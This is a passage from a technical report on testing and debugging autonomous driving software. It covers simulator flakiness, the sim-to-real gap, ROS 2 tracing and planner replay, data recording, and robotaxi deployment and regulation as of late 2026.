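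About a third of Carla scenarios may be flaky, according to *Empirically Evaluating Flaky Tests for Autonomous Driving Systems in Simulated Environments* (Osikowicz, McMinn and Shin, 2025). The team ran 128 scenarios ten times each, and the results of 40 varied between runs. Their follow-up, *Simulation Nondeterminism and Its Impact on Flaky Tests for Autonomous Driving Systems*, used a newer version of Carla and found variation in 96 of 220 scenarios.

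| Study | Simulator and driver | Task | Flaky tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birchler and colleagues | BeamNG, conventional drivers | Keep in lane on an empty road | 1–5% |
| Amini and colleagues | BeamNG, built-in driver | Keep in lane on an empty road | 1% |
| Amini and colleagues | BeamNG, built-in driver | Drive a route with other vehicles | 22–74% |
| Amini and colleagues | Carla, built-in driver | Drive a route with other vehicles | 4–16% |
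| Amini and colleagues | Carla, Pylot (modular) | Drive a route with other vehicles | 0–6% |
| Amini and colleagues | Carla, Transfuser (end-to-end) | Drive a route with other vehicles | 0–40% |
| Osikowicz and colleagues, 2025 | Carla, TransFuser++ (end-to-end) | Drive for about 5 minutes with several hazards | 31% |
| Osikowicz and colleagues, follow-up | Carla, TransFuser++ (end-to-end) | Drive about 150 metres with one hazard | 44% |
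| Osikowicz and colleagues, follow-up | MetaDrive, small neural network | Drive a simple route with other cars | 0.3% |

(The ranges for Amini and colleagues cover different requirements, such as staying in lane or keeping a safe distance.)

The driving task explains much of the spread in flakiness rates. BeamNG's built-in driver had flaky results in 1 per cent of tests on an empty road and in up to 74 per cent with other vehicles around. The low rate in the SDC-Scissor work is therefore probably due to its flat, empty, sunny roads rather than an unusually repeatable simulator.

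The studies also define flakiness differently. Amini and colleagues call a test flaky if the verdict on a requirement changes between pass and fail. Osikowicz and colleagues count any change in the number of violations, so a test with one collision in one run and two in the next is flaky even though the car failed both times. In their most variable 2025 scenario, the car drove through a street barrier in all ten runs, and only Carla's collision count varied, from zero to five. One third is therefore probably too high an estimate of how often a verdict would change.

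Flakiness may also depend on the driving software. Pylot, a modular system, was less flaky than Transfuser, an end-to-end model, in the same simulator. But the comparison covers only one system of each type, and the team ran 1,000 tests with Pylot and only 100 with Transfuser.

Birchler and colleagues discarded their flaky tests, which is risky in richer scenes. Amini and colleagues watched videos of 40 flaky tests and found only one in which the simulation broke the laws of physics (the street vanished from under the car). The others showed unstable driving or small, plausible differences. With Pylot, running each test once revealed 19 failures to keep a safe distance from other vehicles, and running each ten times revealed 66. Discarding every flaky test would have eliminated nearly all of these 66 failures.

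### Making simulated results more reliable

Repeating each test is the simplest remedy, but it is slow. If a vehicle fails three runs out of ten, its true failure rate in that scenario could be anywhere from about 7 to 65 per cent (a 95 per cent interval). The Carla scenarios in *Using Causal Inference to Test Systems with Hidden and Interacting Variables* took about 13 minutes each, so ten runs would take more than two hours. Amini and colleagues trained a classifier to predict from a single run whether a test is flaky, so that testers can repeat only the suspicious tests. The classifier's F1 score, which penalises both missed cases and false alarms, was between 82 and 96 per cent in three set-ups.

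Removing the variation at its source would be better. Chance and colleagues tried the game engine's settings for more deterministic behaviour, but none helped significantly. In the follow-up by Osikowicz and colleagues, all 220 Carla scenarios diverged, 217 of them within the first three sets of sensor data, so most of the variation seems to start while the simulator is setting up the scene. In their 2025 study, the team made MetaDrive fully repeatable by explicitly resetting it before each scenario, but MetaDrive's scenes are much simpler than Carla's and contain no pedestrians.

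Testers can vary the traffic between runs in a repeatable simulator, for example by changing a pedestrian's speed or a driver's reaction time, using random numbers they can reproduce. The share of failed runs then estimates how often the vehicle fails under variation chosen to resemble real traffic. In a flaky simulator, that share also depends on how busy the computer was.

Because any one simulator may be wrong, other researchers look for failures that occur in several. In *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (Sorokin, Biagiola and Stocco, 2025), a search program runs every test in two simulators and favours tests that fail in both. On average, 70 per cent of the failures it found did not depend on the simulator, compared with 47 per cent for searches in a single simulator. The tests covered only lane keeping. Looking for agreement between simulators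 also filters out some real faults, because a failure in only one simulator may come from a detail that the others leave out.

SimFusion, published in November 2026, combines a fast simulator with a detailed one. The fast simulator gives the driving software the true positions of other road users and uses a simplified model of how the car moves. A classifier predicts whether a test would have the same result in both simulators. If so, the test runs in the fast one, and otherwise in the detailed one. In the same amount of time, SimFusion found on average 2.1 times as many failures as testing only in the detailed simulator. All the failures counted were confirmed in the detailed simulator.

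SimFusion found 17 to 22 per cent more failures than a version that chose between the simulators at random, which suggests that the classifier accounts for only a small part of the gain Sorokin and colleagues attribute to it. The method is better at finding failures than at ruling them out. The team took a sample of tests that had passed in the less detailed simulator and reran them in the more detailed one, where 20 per cent failed in the pedestrian scenario and 16 per cent in a motorway scenario.

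Shortening a failing test may make the failure more repeatable. Delta debugging removes parts of the test and keeps each cut if the failure still occurs. When results vary between runs, a single pass after a cut may be luck, so Valle, Ali and Arrieta (July 2026), in *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions*, repeat the runs and compare the results statistically. They save time by trying several cuts before making the full comparison. On lifts, a small rover and a robot arm, the shortened tests often reproduced the failure more reliably than the originals because they contained fewer events that could change the outcome of a run. Nobody has shown that this benefit carries over to cars, though a five-minute drive that ends in a crash seems a good candidate for shortening.

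### From the simulator to the road

The direct way to measure accuracy is to run the same tests in simulation and with a real vehicle on a track, then compare the verdicts. None of the studies of flaky, combined or multi-fidelity simulation did this. *Two is Better Than One* (2023) came a little closer. According to Sorokin and colleagues' 2025 paper, it found that two simulators together predicted the failures of a digital twin better than either did alone. A digital twin is a virtual copy of a particular system, so this was still a comparison between simulations.

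Comparisons between simulators still show how hard it is likely to be to transfer results to the road. In one example from the 2025 paper, the same lane-keeping software drove along the same 70-metre road with three bends in three simulators. It stayed in its lane in one simulator and left it in the other two, so at least one of the results must be wrong for a real car.

They also show why a single rate of agreement can mislead. For SimFusion, the team ran 592 scenarios in both a simple and a detailed simulator. The verdicts agreed in 78.5 per cent of scenarios for Autoware Mini, a small version of the Autoware driving software, and in 62.3 per cent for FrenetiX, a motion planner. Nearly all of this agreement was on passes. Both simulators reported a failure in only 1.7 per cent of scenarios. Where at least one reported a failure, both did so about 7 per cent of the time for Autoware Mini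 and 4 per cent for FrenetiX.

Two simulators whose failures were unrelated would agree in about 77 and 67 per cent of these scenarios, because most tests pass. These percentages are calculated from the paper's precision and recall figures, two sets of which seem to have swapped labels. The simpler simulator's results were therefore almost no help in predicting the detailed one's. If a study of track tests reports 80 per cent agreement, readers need to know how much of it concerns failures.

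This comparison used the detailed simulator as the ground truth. Both systems also run on real research vehicles, a Lexus in Tartu and a Volkswagen van in Munich, so researchers could repeat some of the scenarios on a track.

### Why perception is harder to simulate than planning

A simulator can give a modular planner exactly the kind of object list it receives on the road. If the simulator puts a cyclist 10 centimetres from where a real one would be, the planner will usually make the same decision.

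Perception software receives millions of pixels and laser measurements, and a network may react to differences that people do not notice, such as how wet asphalt reflects a headlight. The problem gets worse with distance because, as Tuncali and colleagues point out, the number of pixels that show a pedestrian falls with the square of the distance. A pedestrian 40 metres away covers a quarter as many pixels as one at 20 metres, so a small flaw in the simulated image can affect a large share of the pixels that show a distant pedestrian. Song and colleagues' interviewees also mentioned such flaws.

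A simulator that leaves out perception can still give results that do not carry over to a more detailed one. When SimFusion's simpler simulator tested Autoware Mini against a car cutting in, it ran about 3,700 tests over six searches and found no failures that the detailed simulator confirmed. Searches in the detailed simulator found 129 failures per run on average. The simpler simulator also simplified the car's motion, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of that from the effect of leaving out perception.

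Testing a planner in simulation has its own difficulties. FrenetiX only plans motion, yet its verdicts agreed less often than Autoware Mini's. This is weak evidence because the scenarios were different. But a planner's result does depend on how the simulated car grips the road and how the other drivers behave. If simulated drivers always brake to let the ego vehicle in, a planner that pushes into small gaps will look safe.

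End-to-end models need realistic images for every test, so they depend most on the part of simulation that is hardest to get right.

### Simulators learned from driving data

Some developers try to narrow the gap between simulation and real driving by training simulators on recordings of real drives. One method trains a network on recordings of a street until it can draw that street from new positions, such as a metre to the left of the recording car's path. World models generate the next moments of video from the previous ones and the vehicle's commands, so they can also produce events that no camera recorded.

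Reconstructions and world models both supply realistic streets without an artist having to build them. Both also update the view as an end-to-end model steers, which a plain recording cannot do. Reconstructions are most reliable close to the original route. If the ego vehicle swerves into the next lane, the network has to infer what the far side of a parked van looks like. A world model has to infer more, and over a long drive its errors can build up until a car changes shape or disappears.

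Developers can measure realism in several ways, and a good score on one does not guarantee a good score on another. To compute the Fréchet inception distance, they pass real and generated images through a trained network and compare the average and spread of the resulting values. This measures whether the images look right as a group, but generated street scenes can score well even with pedestrians in the wrong places. A more relevant check for testing is to run the same detector on a recording and on its reconstruction, and count the objects it finds in only one of them. To check simulated traffic, developers can compare how often simulated and real drivers brake hard or leave small gaps.

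The most useful check is to run the ego vehicle's driving software in a reconstruction of a drive it recorded on the road and see whether it brakes at the same moments. If it doesn't, any failure an engineer then produces by adding a pedestrian is hard to interpret.

Suppose a vehicle hits a pedestrian in a simulation generated by a world model. The collision shows that the driving software can fail on those images, but not that they could occur on a real street. If the pedestrian vanished for three frames before the collision, the fault probably lies in the simulator. If the images look realistic, the engineer can check whether the collision happens again with other random seeds, then in a conventional simulator, and finally on a track with a dummy.

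A pass in simulation is weaker evidence than a failure. Recordings contain very few crashes, so a world model trained on them may learn that traffic situations nearly always end safely, and may generate other drivers who get out of the way. The simulator and the driving model may also share blind spots if they were trained on data from the same fleet. If neither was trained on examples of an overturned lorry, the simulator is unlikely to generate a realistic one for the test.

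### What would settle the question

Simulation can already support a decision not to release software, since a failure in a credible scene needs an explanation. Approving a release is harder, because the developer relies on thousands of passes and needs to know how often a vehicle that passed in simulation would fail the same test in reality.

A developer could measure how often simulated passes are wrong by choosing passes at random from the ODD, including difficult ones, and repeating them on a track. By the formula used for crash-free miles, 300 repeats without a failure would show with 95 per cent confidence that fewer than 1 per cent of such passes are wrong. The developer should also repeat some simulated failures, to check that the simulator distinguishes safe from dangerous driving, and run some track tests twice, because real runs also vary.

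Whether 1 per cent is good enough depends on how often the situation arises. If vehicles meet it once in 10,000 miles, an error rate of 1 per cent could mean one failure per million miles, which is more than Waymo's recent rate of injury crashes (though not every failure would injure someone). If they meet it once in 1,000 miles, the developer would need about 3,000 repeats without a failure to support the same claim of one failure per million miles. Few companies could stage that many for every type of situation, so track tests can check a simulator but cannot cover the whole ODD.

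A developer could also check the simulator by using it to predict driving on the road. Before each release, the developer would publish the simulator's predictions of how often the new software will brake hard, break a traffic rule or need remote help, and would then count these events on the road. If the prediction is 400 cases of hard braking in the first month and the simulator is accurate, the count should fall between about 360 and 440. A count of 550 would show that the simulator is wrong about something that matters. The predictions would have to hold over several releases, including at least one that made the driving worse, because a simulator that always predicts little change will be right most of the time.

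If both checks succeeded, simulated passes would be good evidence for a release within the tested ODD, but they would provide little evidence about situations nobody had thought to simulate. Even a simulator that models school buses perfectly cannot reveal a fault like Waymo's if no scenario includes a bus with its stop arm out.

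## Whether engineers can trace and reproduce a fault

Suppose the vehicle that braked late for the pedestrian behind the van runs modular software on ROS 2 and saved its messages. An engineer begins by lining up the messages in time, counting from the first camera frame that shows the pedestrian. (The times in this example are invented.)

| Message | Normally | In this run |
|---|---|---|
| Object list that includes the pedestrian | 120 ms | 130 ms |
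| Prediction that the pedestrian will cross | 160 ms | 170 ms |
| Planned path that brakes | 270 ms | 570 ms |
| Brake command | 280 ms | 580 ms |

The car braked 300 milliseconds late and, at 50 km/h, travelled 4.2 metres in that time. Almost all of the delay arose between the prediction and the planned path. The planner runs every 100 milliseconds, so it published three paths without braking before one with braking.

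Two different faults could have produced this log. The prediction may have reached the planner late, so the planner used old information for three cycles, or it may have arrived in time and the planner wrongly judged that the car could pass. The log records when each component published a message, but not which messages the planner had received when it started each cycle.

Researchers have studied how to provoke such failures much more than how to find their causes. In *A Systematic Mapping Study on the Debugging of Autonomous Driving Systems*, Shaw, Pennada and colleagues (2026) searched ten years of publications and found only 15 papers on the subject. They distinguish between tracing a fault to a module, to a single message and to a piece of code. The late braking shows why it is hard to trace a fault beyond the module to a particular message or piece of code. A planner may run thousands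 of times in one drive, nearly always correctly, and each of its outputs changes what the sensors detect next. One early mistake can therefore make many later messages look abnormal.

### What the vehicle must have recorded

To get from the late brake command to its cause, the engineer may need five kinds of record:

| Record | Use |
|---|---|
| Sensor data | Check when the pedestrian became visible, and run perception again |
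| Messages between components | Find the first output that was wrong or late |
| Timing | See when each message arrived, when each component ran and what else was using the processor |
| Versions | Restore the same program, settings, network weights, map and sensor calibration |
| Internal state | Restore what the components remembered, such as tracked objects and earlier decisions |

Vehicles also log simpler events, such as braking, steering angle and safety-driver takeovers (*Mutual Benefit*, 2024). Safety drivers also note failures that had no consequences, for example when the car detects an object that is not there. When a robotaxi has no safety driver, its developer has to find these errors in the recordings.

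### Tracing in ROS 2

The standard ROS 2 recorder, rosbag, saves only messages, so it doesn't capture details such as when a callback starts or how long a thread waits for the processor. Tracing records these details. Developers build tracepoints into the software, and each one writes a short timestamped record whenever the program reaches it.

Bédard, Lütkebohle and Dagenais (2022), in *ros2_tracing*, describe a tool that adds tracepoints to ROS 2. It records when a node publishes a message, when another node takes it and when each callback starts and ends. To keep the trace small, it records the names of nodes and topics once, at start-up, and uses identifiers after that. With every tracepoint switched on, a message took on average 0.0033 milliseconds longer to get from its publisher to the receiving callback. A car at 50 km/h moves about a twentieth of a millimetre in that time. The test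 used only two nodes, and Bédard and colleagues accept that the delay could add up on a very busy computer.

They also traced a simulated driving application in which one callback should have run every 100 milliseconds, but one interval lasted 107.8 milliseconds. A trace of the Linux operating system recorded at the same time showed that the thread had waited 9.9 milliseconds for a processor core while other programs competed for it. For the late braking, the same combination of traces would show whether the planner had received the new prediction before each of its three cycles.

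*Message Flow Analysis with Complex Causal Links for Distributed ROS 2 Systems* (Bédard, Lajoie and colleagues, 2022) describes another tool, which links these events into chains. The tool matches each sent message to its arrival, even on another computer, by its publisher and sending time. If a callback publishes something while it handles a message, the tool links the two automatically. If a node stores the message for a timer to use later, the developer has to declare the link in the code. The computers' clocks must also agree. If the receiver's clock is 5 milliseconds behind the sender's, a message that took 3 milliseconds seems to arrive 2 milliseconds before it was sent.

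Lajoie, Bédard and Beltrame (2022) used this method in *Analyze, Debug, Optimize* to follow one camera image through a robot's mapping system. The image took 297.4 milliseconds to reach the displayed map. The mapping node accounted for 191.0 milliseconds, the node that estimates the robot's own motion for 81.4, and the network and message handling for 24.7. Speeding up the network could therefore have cut the total delay by at most about 8 per cent.

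Casini and colleagues describe three tools whose developers applied them to Autoware or built them for similar systems. Autoware Perf estimates the delay of a whole chain, from sensor to command, by combining the measured delays of its steps. It does not follow individual messages, and it combines the delays by convolution, which treats the steps as independent. Suppose two steps each take either 10 or 20 milliseconds, with equal probability. The total is 40 milliseconds a quarter of the time if the steps are independent, but half of the time if a busy processor always slows both at once.

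CARET adds tracepoints that show which messages never arrived, so engineers can tell a lost prediction from a late one. TILDE works while the system is running. Its nodes publish small extra messages that record which inputs led to which outputs, and a detector at the end of the chain reports any missed deadline. With a suitable deadline, TILDE could have reported the late braking path immediately, without anyone analysing a trace.

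Traces also help companies that assemble software from several suppliers. According to *Trace-enabled Timing Model Synthesis* (2023), these integrators often cannot get details of the callbacks because suppliers keep them confidential. Tracing lets integrators work out from outside which callback triggers which, and how long each one takes.

But a timing trace contains no images or object positions. If the planner received the prediction on time, ran for as long as usual and published a path with no braking, the trace looks like that of a normal drive. The same is true if perception reported the pedestrian promptly but wrongly placed them on the pavement. To investigate a wrong decision, the engineer needs the content of the messages and a way to rerun the component.

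### Replaying the inputs of one component

In a replay, the engineer feeds recorded inputs to a component and checks whether it produces the same output. The planner suits this method because its inputs are small and, in both Apollo and Autoware, it gives the same output for the same inputs. But it is hard to know which inputs the planner used in a given cycle, because it uses whatever messages have arrived when the cycle begins.

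One solution is to save the inputs inside the planner. *DeFT* (Huai, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tried this in Apollo and found that it added 50 milliseconds to a planning cycle that normally takes about 220. That is roughly 15,000 times the delay that ros2_tracing adds to a message. The added delay could change the behaviour under investigation.

Their method therefore reconstructs the planner's inputs afterwards from the ordinary message log. For each planned path, it estimates when the planner started, which must be after the message that triggered the cycle and before the path appeared. It then picks the messages that the planner probably had at that moment, preferring recent ones and never going back to an older message than the previous cycle used. It runs the planner on these inputs and compares the new path with the recorded one. The cycles have to run in order because the planner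 carries state from one cycle to the next.

Huai and colleagues tested the method on 658 simulated collisions. It reproduced 97 per cent of the planned paths exactly, while rerunning the whole scenario reproduced about 0.5 per cent. It also reproduced the path that led to the collision every time in all 658 cases. Each of nine reruns of the full scenarios produced between 564 and 598 of the collisions, and only 471 occurred in all nine. In one scenario, Apollo sometimes turned left from a lane meant for going straight and hit a waiting car, but it avoided the collision in 16 of 20 runs.

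With this method, the engineer can tell which of the two explanations for the late braking is right by giving the planner the new prediction in the first of the three cycles. If the planner now brakes, it must have been working with old information during the drive, and the fault lies in the timing. If it still doesn't brake, the fault lies in its decision. A developer can then step through the code. A 2016 tool described by Shaw and colleagues saves a component's complete internal state at the moment of failure, so that its code runs again line by line with the same values.

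Replay is less useful for checking a repair. A test from Huai and colleagues' method passes once the planner stops producing the recorded bad path, but the new path may be bad in another way. The evidence for the method comes entirely from simulation. It should work on logs from real vehicles because it needs only lightweight messages, but real logs may have gaps that simulated logs don't.

### Why the recorded traffic stops being valid

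An engineer has to rerun the drive as a whole to find out whether a repaired car would have stopped in time. A recording alone is not enough, because everything in it depends on how the original car moved.

Suppose the repaired car brakes 0.3 seconds earlier, at 6 m/s². One second after it starts to brake, it is 1.5 metres behind the original car's position in the recording, and by the time both cars have stopped the gap is 4.2 metres. The recorded images show the street from the original car's position, so perception will report the pedestrian as closer than they would be to the repaired car. The planner may then brake harder than it needs to, which widens the gap further. An end-to-end model has the same problem because it receives the same images.

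Other people also reacted to the original car. The pedestrian may have jumped back because the car was still coming. A driver behind who had just enough room in the recording may now hit the repaired car, although a real driver would have seen the brake lights sooner. The recording is therefore reliable only until shortly after the repaired car first acts differently, while the difference is still small.

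After that point, the engineer needs a simulator that can draw the scene from new positions and move the other road users. If these road users keep to their recorded paths, they may pass straight through the ego vehicle. If the simulator lets them react, the engineer can vary their reactions but will get a range of outcomes, because nobody can know what the real road users would have done.

Some tools use reruns to search for causes automatically. ROCAS, which Shaw and colleagues review, removes road users who play no part in a simulated crash. It then reruns the crash with changes and looks for the component whose output first departs from a reference run. ACAV starts from a crash recording, cuts it down to the relevant seconds and searches the messages between components for those that contributed to the crash. Only six of the 15 papers tested their methods with real-world data or in an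 industrial setting.

### What developers fixed in Apollo and Autoware

*A Comprehensive Study of Bug-Fix Patterns in Autonomous Driving Systems* (Chen, Huai and colleagues, 2025) is the largest recent study of faults in open-source driving software. It classifies 1,331 repairs, 338 in Apollo and 993 in Autoware, by what each one changed. The table gives the categories most relevant to tracing and replay. A single repair can fall into several categories.

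| What the repair changed | Apollo | Autoware | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Path and speed planning | 9.2% | 27.3% | 22.9% |
| How data passes through the program | 11.2% | 14.4% | 13.6% |
| Configuration and environment | 7.2% | 7.4% | 7.3% |
| How modules work together | 12.4% | 4.6% | 6.5% |
| Debugging tools, including logging | 4.0% | 3.3% | 3.5% |
| Handling of real-time data | 2.8% | 0.7% | 1.2% |
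| Concurrency | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.3% |

Faults were most common in planning. About half of the planning repairs were to the part that chooses the path, and the most frequent specific change was to how the car avoids obstacles. Flawed algorithms accounted for 887 repairs (877 elsewhere in the same paper).

An engineer who knows only that a car braked late has little reason to suspect a planning fault over a data-flow fault. Both kinds of fault led to problems with stopping, speed, turning and lane position, and sometimes crashed the program itself. Stopping and parking problems alone appear 178 times in the study's counts.

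Some faults are repaired by changing the configuration, so a recording of a drive needs to include the exact settings. If a wrong threshold in a configuration file caused the fault, an engineer who replays the drive with the right program but the default settings may never see it.

Very few repairs dealt with concurrency or real-time data. This suggests most known faults are wrong decisions or wrong data, which timing traces can't reveal. But the study probably undercounts timing faults, because Chen and colleagues included only repairs that changed a single file, and a timing fault often involves several components. Developers are also unlikely to repair a fault they can't reproduce.

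Nobody seems to have counted how often Apollo's or Autoware's developers found that a log was missing or unhelpful. The closest figure is the 3.5 per cent of repairs that improved debugging tools, a category that also includes visual displays and automated analysis. These repairs show that developers found their tools inadequate, but the figure does not measure how often a poor log delayed a repair. In other kinds of software, An Ran Chen and colleagues found bug reports whose attached logs did not show the code that developers later fixed.

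### What recording costs

Sensor data take up most of the space. A 2-megapixel camera recording 30 frames a second at 1.5 bytes per pixel produces 90 megabytes a second, so eight of them produce 2.6 terabytes an hour. Uploading an hour of that data over a 100-megabit-per-second connection would take more than two days. Messages are far smaller. A list of 100 objects, at 100 bytes each and updated ten times a second, comes to 0.36 gigabytes an hour, about 7,000 times less than the images.

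Compression makes the images much smaller, but it discards fine detail, and a perception network may react differently to the compressed images. Huai and colleagues point out that saving large messages, such as raw sensor data, can also slow a driving system down. Sending them to another computer as the car drives is no easier. When Lajoie and colleagues sent a robot's camera images to a second computer over an overloaded wireless network, delays reached 500 milliseconds and many images were lost.

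The law limits recording too. Images of recognisable people and number plates are personal data under European law, so a company needs a legitimate purpose for keeping them and must delete them when that purpose ends. Blurring faces protects people but changes the pixels that the perception software receives. Some countries also restrict exports of vehicle data. For example, China has special rules for video that shows faces or number plates outside the car. If a recording cannot leave the country, the company may have to run its engineers' software there.

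Developers therefore often use event-triggered recording. The vehicle keeps the most recent data, for example the last 30 seconds, in a buffer and saves it only after an event such as a collision, very hard braking, a human takeover or a path rejected by a safety checker. A clip of that length from the eight cameras above is about 22 gigabytes and takes about half an hour to upload. The late braking would probably set off the hard-braking trigger, and the clip would begin before the pedestrian appeared.

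The triggers reflect the faults developers expected. If perception never detects a pedestrian and the car passes 40 centimetres away at a steady speed, none of the four triggers fires. They might also not have fired for the Waymo that slowed for a school bus and then drove on too early, since it neither crashed nor braked suddenly.

The buffer can also start too late. In AUTOSAR's brake assistant, the number of lost frames depended mainly on when each component had started, which could have been hours earlier. The ros2_tracing tool records the names of nodes and topics only at start-up, so unless the vehicle keeps those records separately, an engineer reading the buffer will see identifiers without knowing which components they stand for.

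Developers can reduce these risks by also saving clips at random. If a fleet saves 1 per cent of its driving this way, a fault that occurs 200 times has an 87 per cent chance of appearing in at least one clip (1 − 0.99²⁰⁰), but a fault that occurs once has only a 1 per cent chance. Someone also has to find the fault in the clips. Developers usually search recorded drives with database queries, such as one for rain and a speed of 45 km/h, according to *An Empirical study on LLM-based Log Retrieval for Software Engineering Metadata Management* (2025), a study with the driving-software company Zenseact. The study explores letting them search in ordinary language instead. Neither kind of search can find a pedestrian the software missed if nothing in the data indicates that a pedestrian was there.

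### Which faults engineers can reproduce

Wrong planning decisions in modular software are now the easiest faults to reproduce. The messages that a planner needs are small enough to keep for every drive, whether or not a trigger fired. Huai and colleagues' results suggest that replaying them will nearly always produce the same path.

Perception faults are harder to reproduce because the engineer needs the original sensor data, which the vehicle may have saved only around a trigger. Even then, rounding on graphics processors may make borderline detections appear in some replays and not others, although clear misses should be reproducible. End-to-end models have the same problems. Their output may be repeatable, but they have no messages between modules that engineers could use to trace a fault, which is partly why Shaw and colleagues left them out of their study.

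Engineers can often find the cause of a timing fault without being able to repeat the failure. If tracing was on, they can see that a thread waited too long or a message got lost. In ordinary ROS 2, they cannot reproduce the same delay on demand, but they can add an artificial delay at that point and see whether the car brakes late. Software that runs on logical time can replay the original order of events. If tracing was off, engineers have to switch it on and wait for the fault to return. Because ros2_tracing adds little overhead, there is good reason to leave it on, at least in test vehicles.

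If a failure depends on how other people react, engineers can reproduce it only as a rate, such as three collisions in 100 simulated variations. Intermittent hardware faults may not be reproducible in software. If a camera cable loses contact when the car hits a pothole, the log contains a gap of a few frames. An engineer can replay the gap to see how the software handles it, but has to examine the car to find the loose cable.

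## Whether these weaknesses hold back adoption

People who work on driverless vehicles often claim that weak testability, observability or predictability holds back the vehicles' adoption. The claim covers several decisions. A regulator may refuse a permit because there is too little evidence, an insurer may charge more because it can't estimate the risk, customers may not buy, and residents may object to cars whose behaviour they can't anticipate.

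If these weaknesses block adoption, we would expect fleets to stay small even where operators have money, vehicles and legal permission. We would also expect regulators to cite missing evidence or unexplained behaviour when they refuse or withdraw a permit, and companies that publish a lot about their software to get onto the road sooner than those that publish little. The weaknesses may instead only slow growth and lead to tighter conditions. This is harder to test, because nobody can observe how fast the same fleets would have grown with more transparent software.

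### Deployment in late 2026

In October 2026, Waymo had about 4,000 vehicles and planned to have 20,000 by the end of 2027 (DiMauro, 2026, *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet*). It was operating in 15 American metropolitan areas (Herger, 2026, *Waymo Plans to Increase Its Robotaxi Fleet Fivefold*). California's regulator publishes ride counts, and *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) puts the state's September total at 1,528,823 driverless rides, or about 357,000 a week. Across all its cities, Waymo drives about 50 million miles every quarter (El Español, 2026, *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre*).

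Bloomberg's estimates for 1 September, reproduced in *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?* (Herger, 2026), put roughly two thirds of the fleet in three cities, with more than 1,200 cars in San Francisco, 900 in Los Angeles and 500 in Phoenix. Denver, where winters are snowy, had only a few dozen.

Baidu's Apollo Go is the largest Chinese service for which recent figures exist. It had reached 30 cities by October and drove about 34 million kilometres (21 million miles) in the third quarter, according to 杨's *百度Q3财报* (2026). A person may have been on board to supervise for some of that distance. Of the 350 million kilometres Apollo Go had driven by the middle of the year, about 240 million were fully driverless. Outside mainland China, it runs a commercial service in Dubai, where it doubled its fleet in the third quarter, and it began road tests in London in July, as TechNode's *China's Robotaxi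 enters London for first time* (2026) reports. Its competitor Pony.ai ended 2025 with more than 1,000 robotaxis.

Tesla runs a limited paid service in Texas and Florida with Model Y cars, some of which carry human backup drivers. On 3 September 2026 it added the Cybercab, a two-seater without a steering wheel or pedals, in Austin (Roy, 2026, *Musk pushes regulatory limits with Tesla's Cybercab robotaxi service*). Amazon's Zoox has been giving free rides in Las Vegas and San Francisco.

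Driverless lorries are at a much earlier stage than robotaxis. Aurora began driverless freight runs between Dallas and Houston in May 2025 and passed 100,000 driverless miles that October, a distance Waymo's fleet covers in about four hours. Two weeks after the launch, Aurora put an observer back in the driver's seat because the lorry's manufacturer, Paccar, asked for one. Aurora said the observer wasn't needed for safety.

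Mercedes-Benz won approval in Germany, California and Nevada for a system that lets a private car drive itself in motorway traffic while the driver does something else. The company dropped the option from its revised S-Class in early 2026 because few customers wanted it and it was expensive to develop. Regulators had accepted the evidence for this system, so weak testability probably does not explain its withdrawal.

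These figures suggest that weak testability does not block adoption. Waymo's engineers still can't rule out faults like the one with school buses, yet passengers take over a million rides a month in California. But Waymo's fleet is growing more slowly than the plans require. The school bus recall covered 3,067 vehicles in December 2025, so the fleet has grown by roughly 30 per cent in ten months. It would have to double about every six months to reach 20,000.

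The United States is also a weak test of the claim because carmakers there certify their own vehicles, whereas most other countries require clearance before a new model is launched. The federal standards cover equipment such as brakes and mirrors but include no test of how well the software drives. Federal regulators can investigate or order a recall afterwards, but a company with opaque software does not need their approval to start. Tesla, which publishes far less about its safety evidence than Waymo does, put Cybercabs on the road in Austin after certifying them itself.

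States can ask for more. California requires separate permits for testing with a driver, testing without one and commercial deployment. In early 2026 Tesla had not applied for either of the driverless permits there, although it was already carrying passengers in Texas. This fits the claim that demands for evidence slow companies down, but Tesla may have had other reasons for not applying.

### What outsiders can see

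A regulator or researcher who wants to know how these vehicles behave has to rely on a few official sources, each with large gaps.

| Source | What companies must provide | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Federal crash reports | Serious crashes within five days, other crashes with at least $1,000 of damage monthly | No mileage, and companies can keep the description confidential |
| California collision reports | Collisions of test vehicles that cause any damage or injury, within ten days | Written by the company |
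| California disengagement reports | Each time automated driving ends unexpectedly during testing, once a year | Commercial service is excluded |
| California passenger service data | Rides and miles, including empty ones, every quarter | One state only |
| Event data recorder | Speed, braking and similar signals just before a crash | No images, detected objects or planned path |
| California sensor recording | At least 30 seconds of sensor data before a collision, kept for three years | The public does not see it |

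The federal reports come from an order that NHTSA first issued in 2021. Under the version that took effect in June 2025, a crash counts as serious if someone dies or goes to hospital, the vehicle hits a pedestrian or cyclist, an airbag deploys, or a vehicle has to be towed. The order applies if the automated system was on in the 30 seconds before the crash, so a company can't avoid a report by switching the system off at the last moment. Companies can ask NHTSA to withhold the software version, the description of the crash and whether the vehicle was inside its ODD, as Tesla did for its early robotaxi crashes in Austin. Without the description, researchers know that a crash happened but can't analyze it as Teoh and colleagues did with Waymo's crashes.

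Disengagement reports are easy to misread because a company that tests in difficult traffic and tells its drivers to take over early will report more disengagements than one that tests on empty roads. In 2025, California's motor vehicle department proposed replacing disengagement reports with reports of specific system failures.

American law doesn't require ordinary cars to have an event data recorder, but nearly all new cars have one, and federal rules set what it must store. The traditional requirement is five seconds of data from before the crash, sampled twice a second. A rule from December 2024 extends this to 20 seconds at ten samples a second. That would be enough to show that a car braked late, but not why.

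None of these duties would reveal the near miss with the pedestrian who stepped out from behind the van. The car stopped a few centimetres short, so there was no collision to report and nothing triggered either recorder to save its data. If the car was in commercial service, there was no disengagement report either. Outsiders would learn of the incident only if someone filmed it or the company chose to publish it.

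A planned United Nations regulation would go further by requiring manufacturers to present a safety case, let auditors examine how they manage safety, pass tests on tracks and public roads, and report on how the system performs in service. The vehicle would also have to store data about its automated driving. A UN working party approved the draft in January 2026 and sent it to the full vehicle-rules forum for a vote that June. Many countries in Europe and Asia apply the forum's regulations through type approval, but the United States does not, so the regulation would not change what Waymo or Tesla has to disclose there.

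China has taken a similar course. Since January 2026, it has required new models to have data recorders designed for automated driving. In June, officials finished a mandatory safety standard, which still needed approval. One clause addresses a failure that had stopped a fleet in Wuhan three months earlier.

### Cruise and the missing twenty feet

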